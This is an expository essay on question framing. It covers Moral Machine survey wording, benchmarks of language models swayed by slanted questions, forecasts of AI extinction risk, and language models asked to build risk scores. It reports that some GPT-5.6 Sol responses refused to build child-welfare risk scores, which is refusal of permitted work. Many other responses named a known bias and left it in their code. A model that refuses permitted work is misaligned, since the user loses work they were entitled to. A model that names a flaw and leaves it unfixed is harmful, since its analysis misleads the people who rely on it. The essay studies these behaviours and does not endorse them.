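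Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the method of asking can affect the results, but they thought the new question was also slanted because two of its options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study with a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half the questions, this lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points. But 92.6 percent of people still wanted the car to ignore sex, and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status. The main change was that 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over lawbreakers.

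The Moral Machine team also argued that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when they chose, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. The statistical point is correct, but this is a lot to expect of users. Someone shown a child and an old man has to save one of them, and may save the child while still thinking that a car manufacturer should not make that choice a rule. "Whose death is worse?" and "What should the car take into account?" are different subquestions, so a user can consistently answer "the child's" to the first and "not age" to the second.

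The team's best evidence was previously unpublished data from one part of the website. After judging 13 accidents, users could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 people who did so still tended to favour the young, larger groups, humans and people who crossed legally. On sex and fitness, where the original survey had found weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. The sliders clearly conflicted with the earlier judgements only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but set the slider to equal treatment.

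The sliders were also biased, because each one started roughly where the user's earlier choices had put it. Someone who had just saved ten children found the age slider already set towards children. The team found the same pattern when it looked only at sliders that people had moved, but a person can move a slider and still stop near its starting point. Bigman and Gray's samples roughly matched the populations of two countries, while the slider data came from people who had found a website and stayed on it. Results from both methods support equal treatment by sex and status. The claim that mattered most in practice, that the public wants cars to favour children, remains uncertain.

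The added option, "treat them equally", also left something out. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) points out that it does not tell the car what to do. It rules out some reasons for hitting one person instead of another, but the car will still hit somebody. The car could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or always stay on course. When the researchers replaced the vague option with each of these rules, they found that people preferred impartial treatment and liked staying on course best.

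But that rule has a gap too. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, for instance by first ruling out needless deaths and then choosing at random. They could see the need for this only by thinking of another case, which is also how Simon's architect finds new requirements.

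Equal treatment was a familiar idea, and the original Moral Machine paper discusses the German rule that demands it. The team had a reason to leave the option out, since forcing people to choose let it weigh nine factors against each other, but the omission affected what the team could tell policymakers about the public's values. Users could not have corrected the omission, however many of them noticed it.

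### AI solvers and slanted questions

A question can also leave out an alternative by naming only one answer. For example, "Is this a consumer problem?" doesn't mention that it might be a problem about courts, although a careful solver can still say no. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models resist this kind of slant. Its benchmark, FramingQA, turns 756 situations from law, finance, medicine and robotics into 54,756 questions. The facts stay the same across all the questions about a situation.

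In one legal example, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and does not know whom to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". FramingQA slants the question at three levels:

- At the root level, the question itself names an answer, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the propositional level, the question comes with a premise that favours an answer, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the closed shop. In the multiple-choice version, the question itself stays neutral.
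- At the global level, the premise comes first and the question names the answer as well.

At each level, some versions lean towards the right answer and others towards a wrong one. Kim and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families on the text questions. The models had between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

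The models answered 55 to 62 percent of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. They answered 70 to 90 percent correctly when the question leaned towards the right answer, and 48 to 62 percent when it leaned towards a wrong one. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the question leaned towards a wrong answer, for the smallest and largest model in each of three families.

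| Model (billions of parameters) | Question names a wrong answer | Premise favours a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7) | 27.5 | 85.2 | 35.2 |
| Mistral (24) | 54.5 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 29.3 | 78.4 | 37.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 47.7 | 77.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 34.3 | 76.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 61.0 | 67.4 | 58.9 |

The smaller models often agreed with whatever answer was named in the question. A premise slanted towards a wrong answer did much less harm. The scores with these premises are oddly high, since even the lowest is above the highest score on the neutral questions. The premises therefore can't have been very misleading, and may even have contained useful hints.

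Few models were consistent. The best model answered every multiple-choice version correctly for 35 percent of situations, and the worst did so for 1.4 percent. On yes-or-no questions, no model got every version right for even one situation. A perfect score was unlikely, because each situation had more than 54 yes-or-no versions and the models averaged only 52 to 61 percent, where guessing would give 50. They were failing at the task itself as well as being swayed by the wording. In a separate test with a simulated household robot running on GPT-4.1 mini, misleading instructions lowered the share of the task completed by only a few percentage points.

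These models are small by the standards of December 2026, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The larger model in each family resisted wrong suggestions better, so today's leading systems may well do better still. Kim and colleagues left closed models and written reasoning to later work.

FramingQA also does not test whether a model notices that something is missing, because the right answer is always available, either among the four options or as a plain yes or no. The students with the shortened car diagram had a harder task, and a risk score is far more limited still, since it can only estimate the quantity its designers chose to predict, even if they chose the wrong one. A more direct test would delete the correct category from the multiple-choice questions, add "none of these", and count how often a model picks that option.

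## Measuring which subquestions matter in forecasts of AI risk

Omitting a subquestion does harm only if its answer would have changed the conclusion. If people could measure in advance how much each answer would matter, choosing subquestions might become a bounded procedure. They would list many candidates, score each one and keep the best, without needing a general understanding of the problem.

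The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. FRI wanted to find the nearer-term events that would most change people's answers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its results.

### From interviews to questions

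Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely to happen by 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot if they did. After choosing the best one, the interviewee repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches wherever an event may or may not happen, with a forecast for the main question at the end of each branch.

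A team of question writers turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with checkable answers. One is about AI systems that take away people's ordinary freedoms. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year, keep at least 5 percent of its voting-age citizens out of a national election, or cross any of several similar thresholds.

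Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. The writers sometimes dropped conditions to make an event more probable because of how FRI scored the questions.

### How the score works

Let U be the main question and c a possible crux. P(U) is a forecaster's present probability that the answer to U is yes. P(U|c) is the forecast if the answer to the crux is yes, and P(U|¬c) the forecast if it is no. The value of information (VOI) is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

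VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(¬c) × D(P(U|¬c), P(U))

D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability a is from an old probability b. It is in bits here because the logarithms are base 2. A crux that completely settled the main question would have the highest possible VOI, which for a forecaster who starts at p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). FRI divides VOI by this maximum to compare forecasters who start at very different probabilities.

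Suppose a forecaster puts the main question at 10 percent and is considering two cruxes.

| | Crux A | Crux B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 1% |
| Forecast after a yes | 30% | 60% |
| Forecast after a no | 5% | about 9.5% |
| Average shift in the forecast | 8 points | 1 point |
| Value of information | 0.064 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Share of the maximum (0.469 bits) | 13.6% | 2.4% |

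A yes to crux B would change the forecast much more than a yes to crux A, with a divergence of 1.08 bits against 0.22. But a yes to crux B has only a 1 percent chance, and a no would change almost nothing. When each answer is weighted by its probability, crux A is nearly six times as valuable, which is why dramatic, improbable events usually make poor cruxes. The simple average shift, which was enough for the daughter's decision about her father, also ranks crux A higher. The two measures differ most near 0 and 100 percent, where the divergence counts a move from 1 to 10 percent almost nine times as heavily as one from 50 to 59.

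Once someone has supplied the candidate subquestions and the probabilities, a machine can calculate which subquestions to choose. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses this method to decide what to ask its user. The agent predicts how the user might answer each possible question and calculates how far each answer would shift its beliefs. But it starts from a given set of factors that might matter, and it doesn't score any factor missing from that set.

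### The ratings

FRI could not ask busy people to study 75 questions, so it first had eight superforecasters spend about a minute on each. It used these quick judgments, among other things, to narrow the list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and seven of them later rated a set of popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven experts also rated a few of the questions each.

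The superforecasters rated 13 interview questions, and nine of them scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions about events up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones. For later dates they were eleven times more informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The popular questions were easy to beat. They include whether a language model will play chess well and what will happen in robot football, and people presumably answer them for fun. The filter had also removed most of the weaker interview questions. As a check, the team kept two questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, and these scored 0.26 and 0.02 percent of the maximum, no better than the best popular questions. But the filter was unreliable. It had rejected the highest-scoring question, about AI systems killing more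 than a million people, which the team brought back for the later survey.

With so few raters, one person can change the result. One superforecaster gave the question about lost freedoms only a 0.5 percent chance of a yes, but would have raised their forecast of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if the answer were yes. That response scored 25 percent of the maximum and lifted the group's average to 3.55 percent. The other seven averaged about 0.5 percent, and three of them would not have changed their forecasts. Without the outlier, the ninefold advantage shrinks to about sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues kept it because an outlier among eight people may represent a real minority view, which is reasonable but makes the ranking fragile. They found no difference between any two questions that was large enough to rule out chance.

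The forecasts behind the scores may not be reliable either. Many raters first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their own estimate of the main question, and had to revise them. Seven of the superforecasters later worked through every combination of four cruxes. Their average estimate of extinction risk was then 0.94 percent, compared with 0.25 percent in the main survey, because two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether news in the intervening months or the exercise itself caused those two increases. If the exercise did, answering subquestions changed the answer to the main question before any of the events in the subquestions had happened.

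Nobody can yet check the scores against events. The earliest questions resolve by 2030, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public set of ten of the questions, stays open until 2100. In 2030 researchers will be able to see whether the raters change their minds as much as they expected to, but not whether they are right to.

### Why the two groups valued different questions

The experts who rated the questions put the risk of extinction at 17 percent on average. Both groups gave fairly high scores to the questions about lost freedoms and about power-seeking AI, but disagreed sharply about several others. The table shows each question's share of the maximum score and, in brackets, the factor by which a "yes" answer would multiply the risk.

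| A yes means that | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% (×23) | not asked |
| AI systems take away many people's freedoms (2030) | 3.55% (×13) | 1.26% (×1.9) |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that was seeking power (2050) | 1.59% (×2.4) | 3.00% (×1.4) |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible (2030) | 1.37% (×1.9) | 0.18% (×0.8) |
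| AI investment is high and safety work is going badly (2070) | 0.54% (×1.3) | 10.19% (×4.2) |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37% (×0.8) | 14.71% (×1.5) |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, and it is aligned if it does what people intend. The experts would be more worried if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, while the superforecasters would be slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. An expert who expects AGI well before 2070 would instead conclude that AGI existed but nobody could make it safe.

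The superforecasters seemed to learn most from visible harm. People who doubt the risk tend to regard alignment as an ordinary technical problem that engineers will solve when they have to, so they learn little from news of slow progress. The study cannot show whether training, forecasting skill or prior opinion explains the difference between the two groups, since all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical.

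Even people who knew the experts' views well could not reliably predict their cruxes. Five colleagues and collaborators of the FRI team tried to pick the questions that experts worried about AI risk would find informative. For 2030, their ratings were negatively correlated with the experts' ratings. A question from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the experts' questions for that year. The colleagues did moderately well on the later questions.

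Whether a subquestion is a crux therefore depends on who is forecasting. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* makes the related point that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and suggests borrowing another person's decomposition and filling in one's own probabilities. This also complicates one test for whether a list of subquestions reflects a value judgment, which is whether a competent person with different priorities would have drawn up a different list. The superforecasters and the experts would have drawn up different lists even if their priorities had been the same.

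The choice of main question depends on values, and the score does not assess that choice. Extinction by 2100 does not include a disaster that leaves a billion people alive, or a permanent dictatorship that rules with the help of AI. Someone who cares about those outcomes would choose another main question, and every score would change. The score also measures how much an answer changes a belief without considering whether anyone could still act on it. For example, a government would learn a great deal from the superforecasters' top question only after AI had killed a million people.

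### Testing cruxes against market prices

Prediction markets allow a faster check. People bet on future events there, so the price of a bet works as a probability that changes from hour to hour. For *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to write a crux for each of 293 questions from the market Polymarket. A model saw up to ten news articles and had to name an event that would be settled within a given 30-day period. Another AI system then found the date the event was settled, and the researchers measured how far the market price had moved between the day before and the day after. Only one answer to each crux comes true, so the method cannot grade a single crux, but the average over many of a model's cruxes estimates their value of information.

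The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. A moment picked at random scored 0.007, and the moment of the largest price change, picked in hindsight, scored 0.129. For a question that starts at 50 percent, these scores correspond to moves of about 7, 5 and 21 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but the five weaker models did not clearly beat it. The hindsight score is an unfair standard because the largest move often follows a surprise that nobody could have named in advance.

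The scores rose with the models' general capability (a correlation of 0.90), but this figure is rough because there were only eight models and the margins of error were wide. If the correlation holds, the stronger models released since then should write better cruxes. It is some evidence that choosing good questions takes general ability, which is a premise of the argument about bounded tools, but also that a broad AI system can have that ability.

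Part of the score depends on timing. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the crux of whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the crux of whether they would arrest and charge one. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when the price had already moved, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Dai and colleagues conclude that the exact criterion matters as well as the event. That is true for a trader, but a museum director deciding what to watch would have learned much the same from either question.

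The cruxes did help other forecasters. When Dai and colleagues gave three smaller models the cruxes written by Claude Opus 4.6 and their answers, the models' average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better.

### Whether a model can predict its own cruxes

The easiest way to list the subquestions a model's conclusion will depend on is to ask the model. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested how good such lists are in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had a model forecast the same event several times and defined a crux as a factual subquestion that the forecasts answered differently and for which another answer might have changed the conclusion.

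Their main test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, forecast each game nine times from different combinations of scouting reports. The model then compared every pair of forecasts and listed the facts they disagreed on. Separately, it read all the reports and predicted where its forecasts would disagree. The researchers took up to 25 questions from each list and grouped those that meant the same thing.

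Only 13.4 percent of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. This gap means that the two lists were about systematically different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. Three other model families showed a gap in the same direction. A test on 15 Metaculus events did too, but in that test the predicting model had not seen the news that the forecasts relied on.

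Some of the missed cruxes look unimportant. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which anyone could look up. Reber and colleagues counted every disagreement equally, so their results don't show how many of the missed cruxes would have changed a forecast much. They also used mostly small models.

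Still, the result fits Simon's description of the architect, who discovers what the problem requires by working on it. When the model extracted cruxes from one finished forecast, the overlap was 18.8 percent, much closer to the shuffled figure of 25.1 for that comparison. A bounded tool could make several attempts and compare them, though this would take more computing. But the comparison would reveal only points on which the attempts differ, and they may all overlook the same thing, as most people did with the shortened diagram of the car.

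### Questions that AI systems write

AI systems can already write forecasting questions in bulk. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch. Its agents turned 2,500 news articles and company analyses into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents then checked the drafts for ambiguity, triviality and duplication, and 1,499 passed. A human expert checked 100 of these and found that three had no valid answer, so the researchers estimated a failure rate of about 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent at Metaculus, where people write the questions.

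A clear question may still be of little use. One question was whether at least eight F-16 fighters of a particular type would arrive in Bulgaria by the end of 2025, which matters to few people outside Bulgaria's air force. Bosse and colleagues made relevance to decisions only a secondary aim because it depends on who is deciding.

They also tested whether decomposition improves forecasts. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, GPT-5 researched and forecast each of them, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But the forecasts with subquestions also drew on more research, most of it two days more recent, and this extra research may explain the gain. A fair test would compare them with forecasts that used the same amount of fresh research but no subquestions.

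A much less favourable account comes from Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*. Adler leads the question team at Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, and tried four AI systems on the war in Ukraine:

- ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto anything the Security Council proposes.
- Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures would be available.
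- Claude asked whether sanctions would cross a 50 percent threshold without explaining how to measure them.
- Grok often wrote questions that nobody could answer until long after the fighting ended.

Adler writes such questions for a living and admits to being pleased with the result. The article gives no scores and does not compare the drafts with human ones. The faults are still believable, and they don't contradict the low failure rate at FutureSearch, whose system discarded nearly nine in ten drafts. A checking agent could catch an undefined threshold with little information about the war, but it would need to predict Russia's vote to flag a question about the Security Council as nearly worthless.

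### Questions that officials did not ask

In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (April 2026), JamesN, a former policy adviser at the British Treasury, made a more basic complaint. Forecasters spend weeks on the wording of a question, JamesN wrote, but senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, and they receive precise answers to questions they never asked. The evidence is personal experience, and JamesN runs an organisation that trains officials in forecasting and would gain if funders moved money from forecasting platforms to training. But the low scores of the popular questions in FRI's study also give the complaint some support.

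Conditional trees would help an official who knows the main question and wants to find the events to watch. They would help less if the official doesn't know it, because there is no forecast for a crux to change until somebody chooses the main question. One reader replied to JamesN that clients need a clear enough idea of their goals and how to measure them, and that many don't have one. The daughter would face the same difficulty with her father. A better estimate of his fall risk might score highly if she asks whether he will be safe, and close to zero if she asks whether his remaining years will go well.

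## What to predict: risk scores in health care and child welfare

A hospital or child protection agency that commissions a risk score has to choose a main question. The software will predict whatever quantity its designers choose, and they tend to choose one that is already in the records.

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex medical needs. Places are scarce, so the systems use risk scores to choose patients. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues published a study of one widely used commercial score, which predicted future medical spending as a proxy for need. Oregon's formula had at least weighed cost against health gains, while this score predicted cost alone. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to health care is unequal, white patients seek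 treatment more often than equally sick Black patients and run up higher bills. Black patients were therefore less likely to get a place than white patients with the same needs.

Checking the predictions against actual bills would not have exposed the problem. Zhang and Coston (2026) point out in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that the score seemed to predict costs equally well for Black and white patients, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker.

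Obermeyer's team estimated that closing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That increase reflects the size of the gap, and a new target might close only part of it, though *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* presents the full increase as the effect of replacing the proxy. *Risk scores* reports that predicting a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the team's later, corrected algorithm as much fairer and more accurate, but notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

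The choice of target therefore affected who got help, even with the same patients and records. An insurer that wants to hold down its spending might reasonably ask who will cost the most, but cost was the wrong target for a programme meant to help the patients with the greatest medical need. Recognising the mistake required knowing that access to care in the United States is unequal, which billing records do not show. *AI health literacy* suggests that several groups each lacked some of the knowledge needed to spot the problem. The data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a cost measure, the compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and the clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment. This is conjecture, but it would explain how such a flawed score came into wide use.

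More than one person may choose the target. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed data scientists at work for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). According to Zhang and Coston, the pair found that turning an organisation's goals into a technical objective takes judgment and negotiation. Patients seldom take part in that negotiation, so a target that suits everyone involved may not suit them.

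### Outcomes that past decisions changed

A target can mislead even when the recorded outcome is close to what the agency cares about. Zhang and Coston study one cause, the effect of earlier decisions on the recorded outcomes, which they call decision dependency.

When someone calls a child protection hotline, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case. That means opening an investigation, which can lead to services such as counselling and home visits. The records show whether anyone referred the child again within six months. But the worker needs to know how likely a new referral is if the agency does nothing.

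In a hypothetical group of 100 similar children, 80 got services, and 8 of them (10 percent) had a new referral. Of the 20 who got no services, 10 (50 percent) had one. A model trained on all 100 records would give the next similar child a risk of 18 percent, which is low because most of the children got help and it worked. A worker who saw that number might screen the case out, although the risk without help is 50 percent.

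The table adds two more invented groups of the same size.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that got services | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| New referrals among children with services | 10% | 20% | 55% |
| New referrals among children without services | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded rate | 18% | 29% | 57.5% |
| Reduction in risk from services | 40 points | 10 points | 5 points |

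Suppose the agency can help only two of the three groups. Ranking them by recorded rate would select B and C, ranking them by risk without services would select A and C, and ranking them by how much services help would select A and B. The recorded rate is the wrong quantity to use, because effective help in the past lowered group A's rate. The other two rankings are both defensible. Zhang and Coston mention that employment services face the same choice, between the people with the worst prospects and the people who would benefit most. They built their tests around the worst prospects. An official who preferred to do the most good per place would not be making a mistake, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

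In symbols, let X be what the records show about a child beforehand, let T be 1 if the child got services and 0 if not, and let Y be the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have without services, which nobody observes for a child who got them. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for children like this one. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X]. Under certain assumptions the records can supply it:

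E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality assumes that, without services, the children who got them would have fared the same as children with the same recorded features who did not. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability. The second holds because, for children who got no services, the observed outcome is the outcome without services. The data must also include some children without services for every combination of recorded features for which the agency needs a prediction.

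The simplest correction is to train the model only on the cases without services. Another is to train it on all the cases, with T as an input, and set T to 0 when making predictions. A third is to train it only on the cases without services but give more weight to children from groups that usually received them. In group A, one child in five got no services, so each of those children counts five times, and the 10 new referrals become 50 out of 100.

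All three corrections depend on the assumption, which could easily be false. A worker may screen out a call because a competent aunt is already staying with the family, a fact missing from the data. Such children are safer than their records suggest, so a model trained on them would underestimate the risk to children who were screened in.

Group A is also an extreme example. In real data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the recorded rate was 25 percent, and researchers estimated that it would have been 30 percent if the agency had screened everyone out. The average error was about 5 percentage points. It would be larger for children whom services helped a lot, so a score that ignores the effect of services is most likely to miss those children.

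### Eleven models and seven prompts

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models spot this problem when asked to build a risk score. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. The newer five were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The model had to predict new referrals in child welfare, the cost of a patient's care in health care, and, in employment, the later earnings of people who might enter a job-training programme. The child-welfare records were invented, the health records were a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, and the employment data came from a well-known study of job training. Each request described the task, explained the columns, showed ten sample rows and asked for code. Zhang and Coston varied the additional guidance across seven versions, from none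 to full instructions. They made two versions of the child-welfare data and sent every request 30 times, which produced 9,240 responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the code would estimate the outcome without intervention. Nobody ran the code. Zhang or Coston checked a sample by hand and agreed with the judge on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. The table shows the percentage of responses that chose the intended target, for five of the seven versions.

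| What the prompt added | Older models: child welfare / health / employment | Newer models: child welfare / health / employment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 0 / 20 | 23 / 2 / 78 |
| A plain description of the setting | 51 / 57 / 51 | 100 / 99 / 99 |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68 / 72 / 78 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| The target in symbols, with the main assumption | 93 / 96 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
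| An instruction to train only on untreated cases | 99 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Two models produced nearly all the unprompted successes in child welfare. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the intended target in 24 of its 30 responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of its 30, while the other three newer models had 3 successes in 90 responses combined. In employment, both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded every time, so Fable 5.1 could make the correction but usually didn't in child welfare. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment data gave the models an advantage, because statisticians have long used it to study how treatment affects outcomes. If they are right, the models succeeded in employment partly because the exercise was familiar.

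The 2 percent in health care is partly excusable because the correction would barely change the average prediction there. Only 0.9 percent of the patients were in the care-management programme, whereas about half of the children were investigated. The correction could still matter for the sickest patients if the programme had enrolled many of them.

A model that answered every request in the health setting correctly by this standard would still be predicting cost, and could rebuild the score that Obermeyer's team criticised. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that correcting for past decisions does not fix a poor proxy. They chose to test decision dependency because, unlike a poor proxy, it has a definite fix that a judge can look for in code. Their results therefore cover a part of framing that is unusually well defined and that researchers had already described in print.

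### Responses that named the problem and left it in

Without guidance, 80 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses stated that past screening had affected the recorded outcomes and explained why that was a problem. Most of those responses still used the outcomes for training. Zhang and Coston found that 57 percent of responses in child welfare, 40 percent in health care and 14 percent in employment named the problem without fixing it.

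Many of the responses that didn't choose the intended target included a warning. One employment response noted that its model "predicts outcomes under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment" and does not estimate earnings without training. The share of responses that either chose the intended target or gave such a warning was 65 percent in child welfare, 92 percent in employment and only 19 percent in health care. Doing what the user asked and explaining why it wasn't quite what they needed would deserve some credit, although a busy user might not read the warning.

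Most responses predicted the column that records new referrals, perhaps partly because the request asked for a model of that column. But the model's stated purpose, to help "inform future screening decisions", suggested a different target. A person would probably have asked which was meant. A model could have raised the question in its answer, but it could not get a reply because each exchange consisted of a single request and a single response.

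The argument about bounded tools starts from the premise that a solver doesn't check whether it received the right question. That premise is too strong for child welfare, where most of the newer models' responses did check and then answered the question as worded. None of the newer models refused, but in 44 child-welfare responses from older models, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model declined to build a score for individual children and cited concerns about ranking children and families. GPT-5.6 Sol offered code for overall rates instead. Zhang and Coston left these responses out of the percentages, which makes sense when the subject is choosing a target, but they are the only ones in which a model challenged the decision to have a score at all.

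### What the "plain description" contained

The jump from 23 to 100 percent suggests that a little context is enough for a tool to frame the problem correctly, but that depends on what the context contains. The shortest description in the child-welfare setting said that the score would support screening decisions and that the agency might offer services to the cases it screened in. It added that screening "may have protective effects", so later outcomes might differ between cases screened in and cases screened out. It also said that the model could use the screening column in training but that the final score should not require it.

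Anyone who can write that paragraph has already found the problem. The newer models could work out the statistics once somebody had pointed out the missing consideration, much as people shown the full diagram of the car remembered the ignition. They did better than the older models, which got the target right only about half the time with the same description. But this is weak evidence of how a model would do with an ordinary description from someone who hadn't seen the problem. The prompt without guidance is closer to that case, because its list of columns included the fact that the agency had referred the screened-in families for counselling, home visits and case management.

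Writing the longer description required some knowledge of two fields. A hotline worker knows that services are supposed to prevent new referrals, and a statistician knows that training a model on outcomes changed by treatment requires a correction. Neither has to know the other's job well, and a checklist could supply much of this knowledge by including a question about whether earlier decisions might have changed the recorded outcomes. Zhang and Coston propose guidelines along these lines, though nobody has tested them in practice. But a checklist covers only problems that somebody has already described, and it can't determine whether the agency should give priority to the neediest children or to those whom services would help most.

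Anthropic's research on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, also suggests that knowledge of the subject matters. People mostly decide what to build, and the agent decides how. Experts in the subject succeed more often and recover more easily from misunderstandings, but not because they are better programmers. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the finding fits a task where the hard part is explaining what hotline workers do.

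When the prompt very explicitly instructed models to train only on untreated cases, they nearly always did, but they seldom mentioned the method's assumptions. Among responses that used a correct method, only 2.4 percent from the older models and 21 percent from the newer ones mentioned at least one. If the calls that workers screened out really did differ from those they screened in, the analyst would get a competent analysis with no warning that its result might be wrong. Nesta, a British innovation charity, saw a similar problem when it gave an AI agent a study that its own analysts had already done. The analysts had concluded that the data violated core assumptions of the method, but the agent did not reach that conclusion in any of its runs.

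Context can also push a model towards a conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) tested three AI agents on identical samples of financial data, asking whether an investor could profit by timing the market. Some runs included a sentence claiming that earlier research had found a signal, and others included a sentence claiming that timing was very unlikely to work. Replacing the sceptical sentence with the optimistic one raised the share of positive conclusions from 32 to 61 percent for one agent, from 19 to 59 percent for another and from 34 to 87 percent for the third. Some shift is reasonable, since earlier research is evidence, but the optimistic sentence also produced more positive conclusions in samples that contained no signal.

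Fixing the target in advance doesn't remove this influence. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts the same data, the same hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The analysts still disagreed because they made different choices about which variables to include and how to calculate the uncertainty. When the prompt changed from calling the hypothesis implausible to urging the analyst to search for support, the share of analyses that supported it rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. That is less alarming than the result with the financial data, and the models were also older.

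### Analysts who followed their agent

The analyst is supposed to supply the context and check the target. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the same study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

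Each participant worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. Along the way they had to make four choices, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

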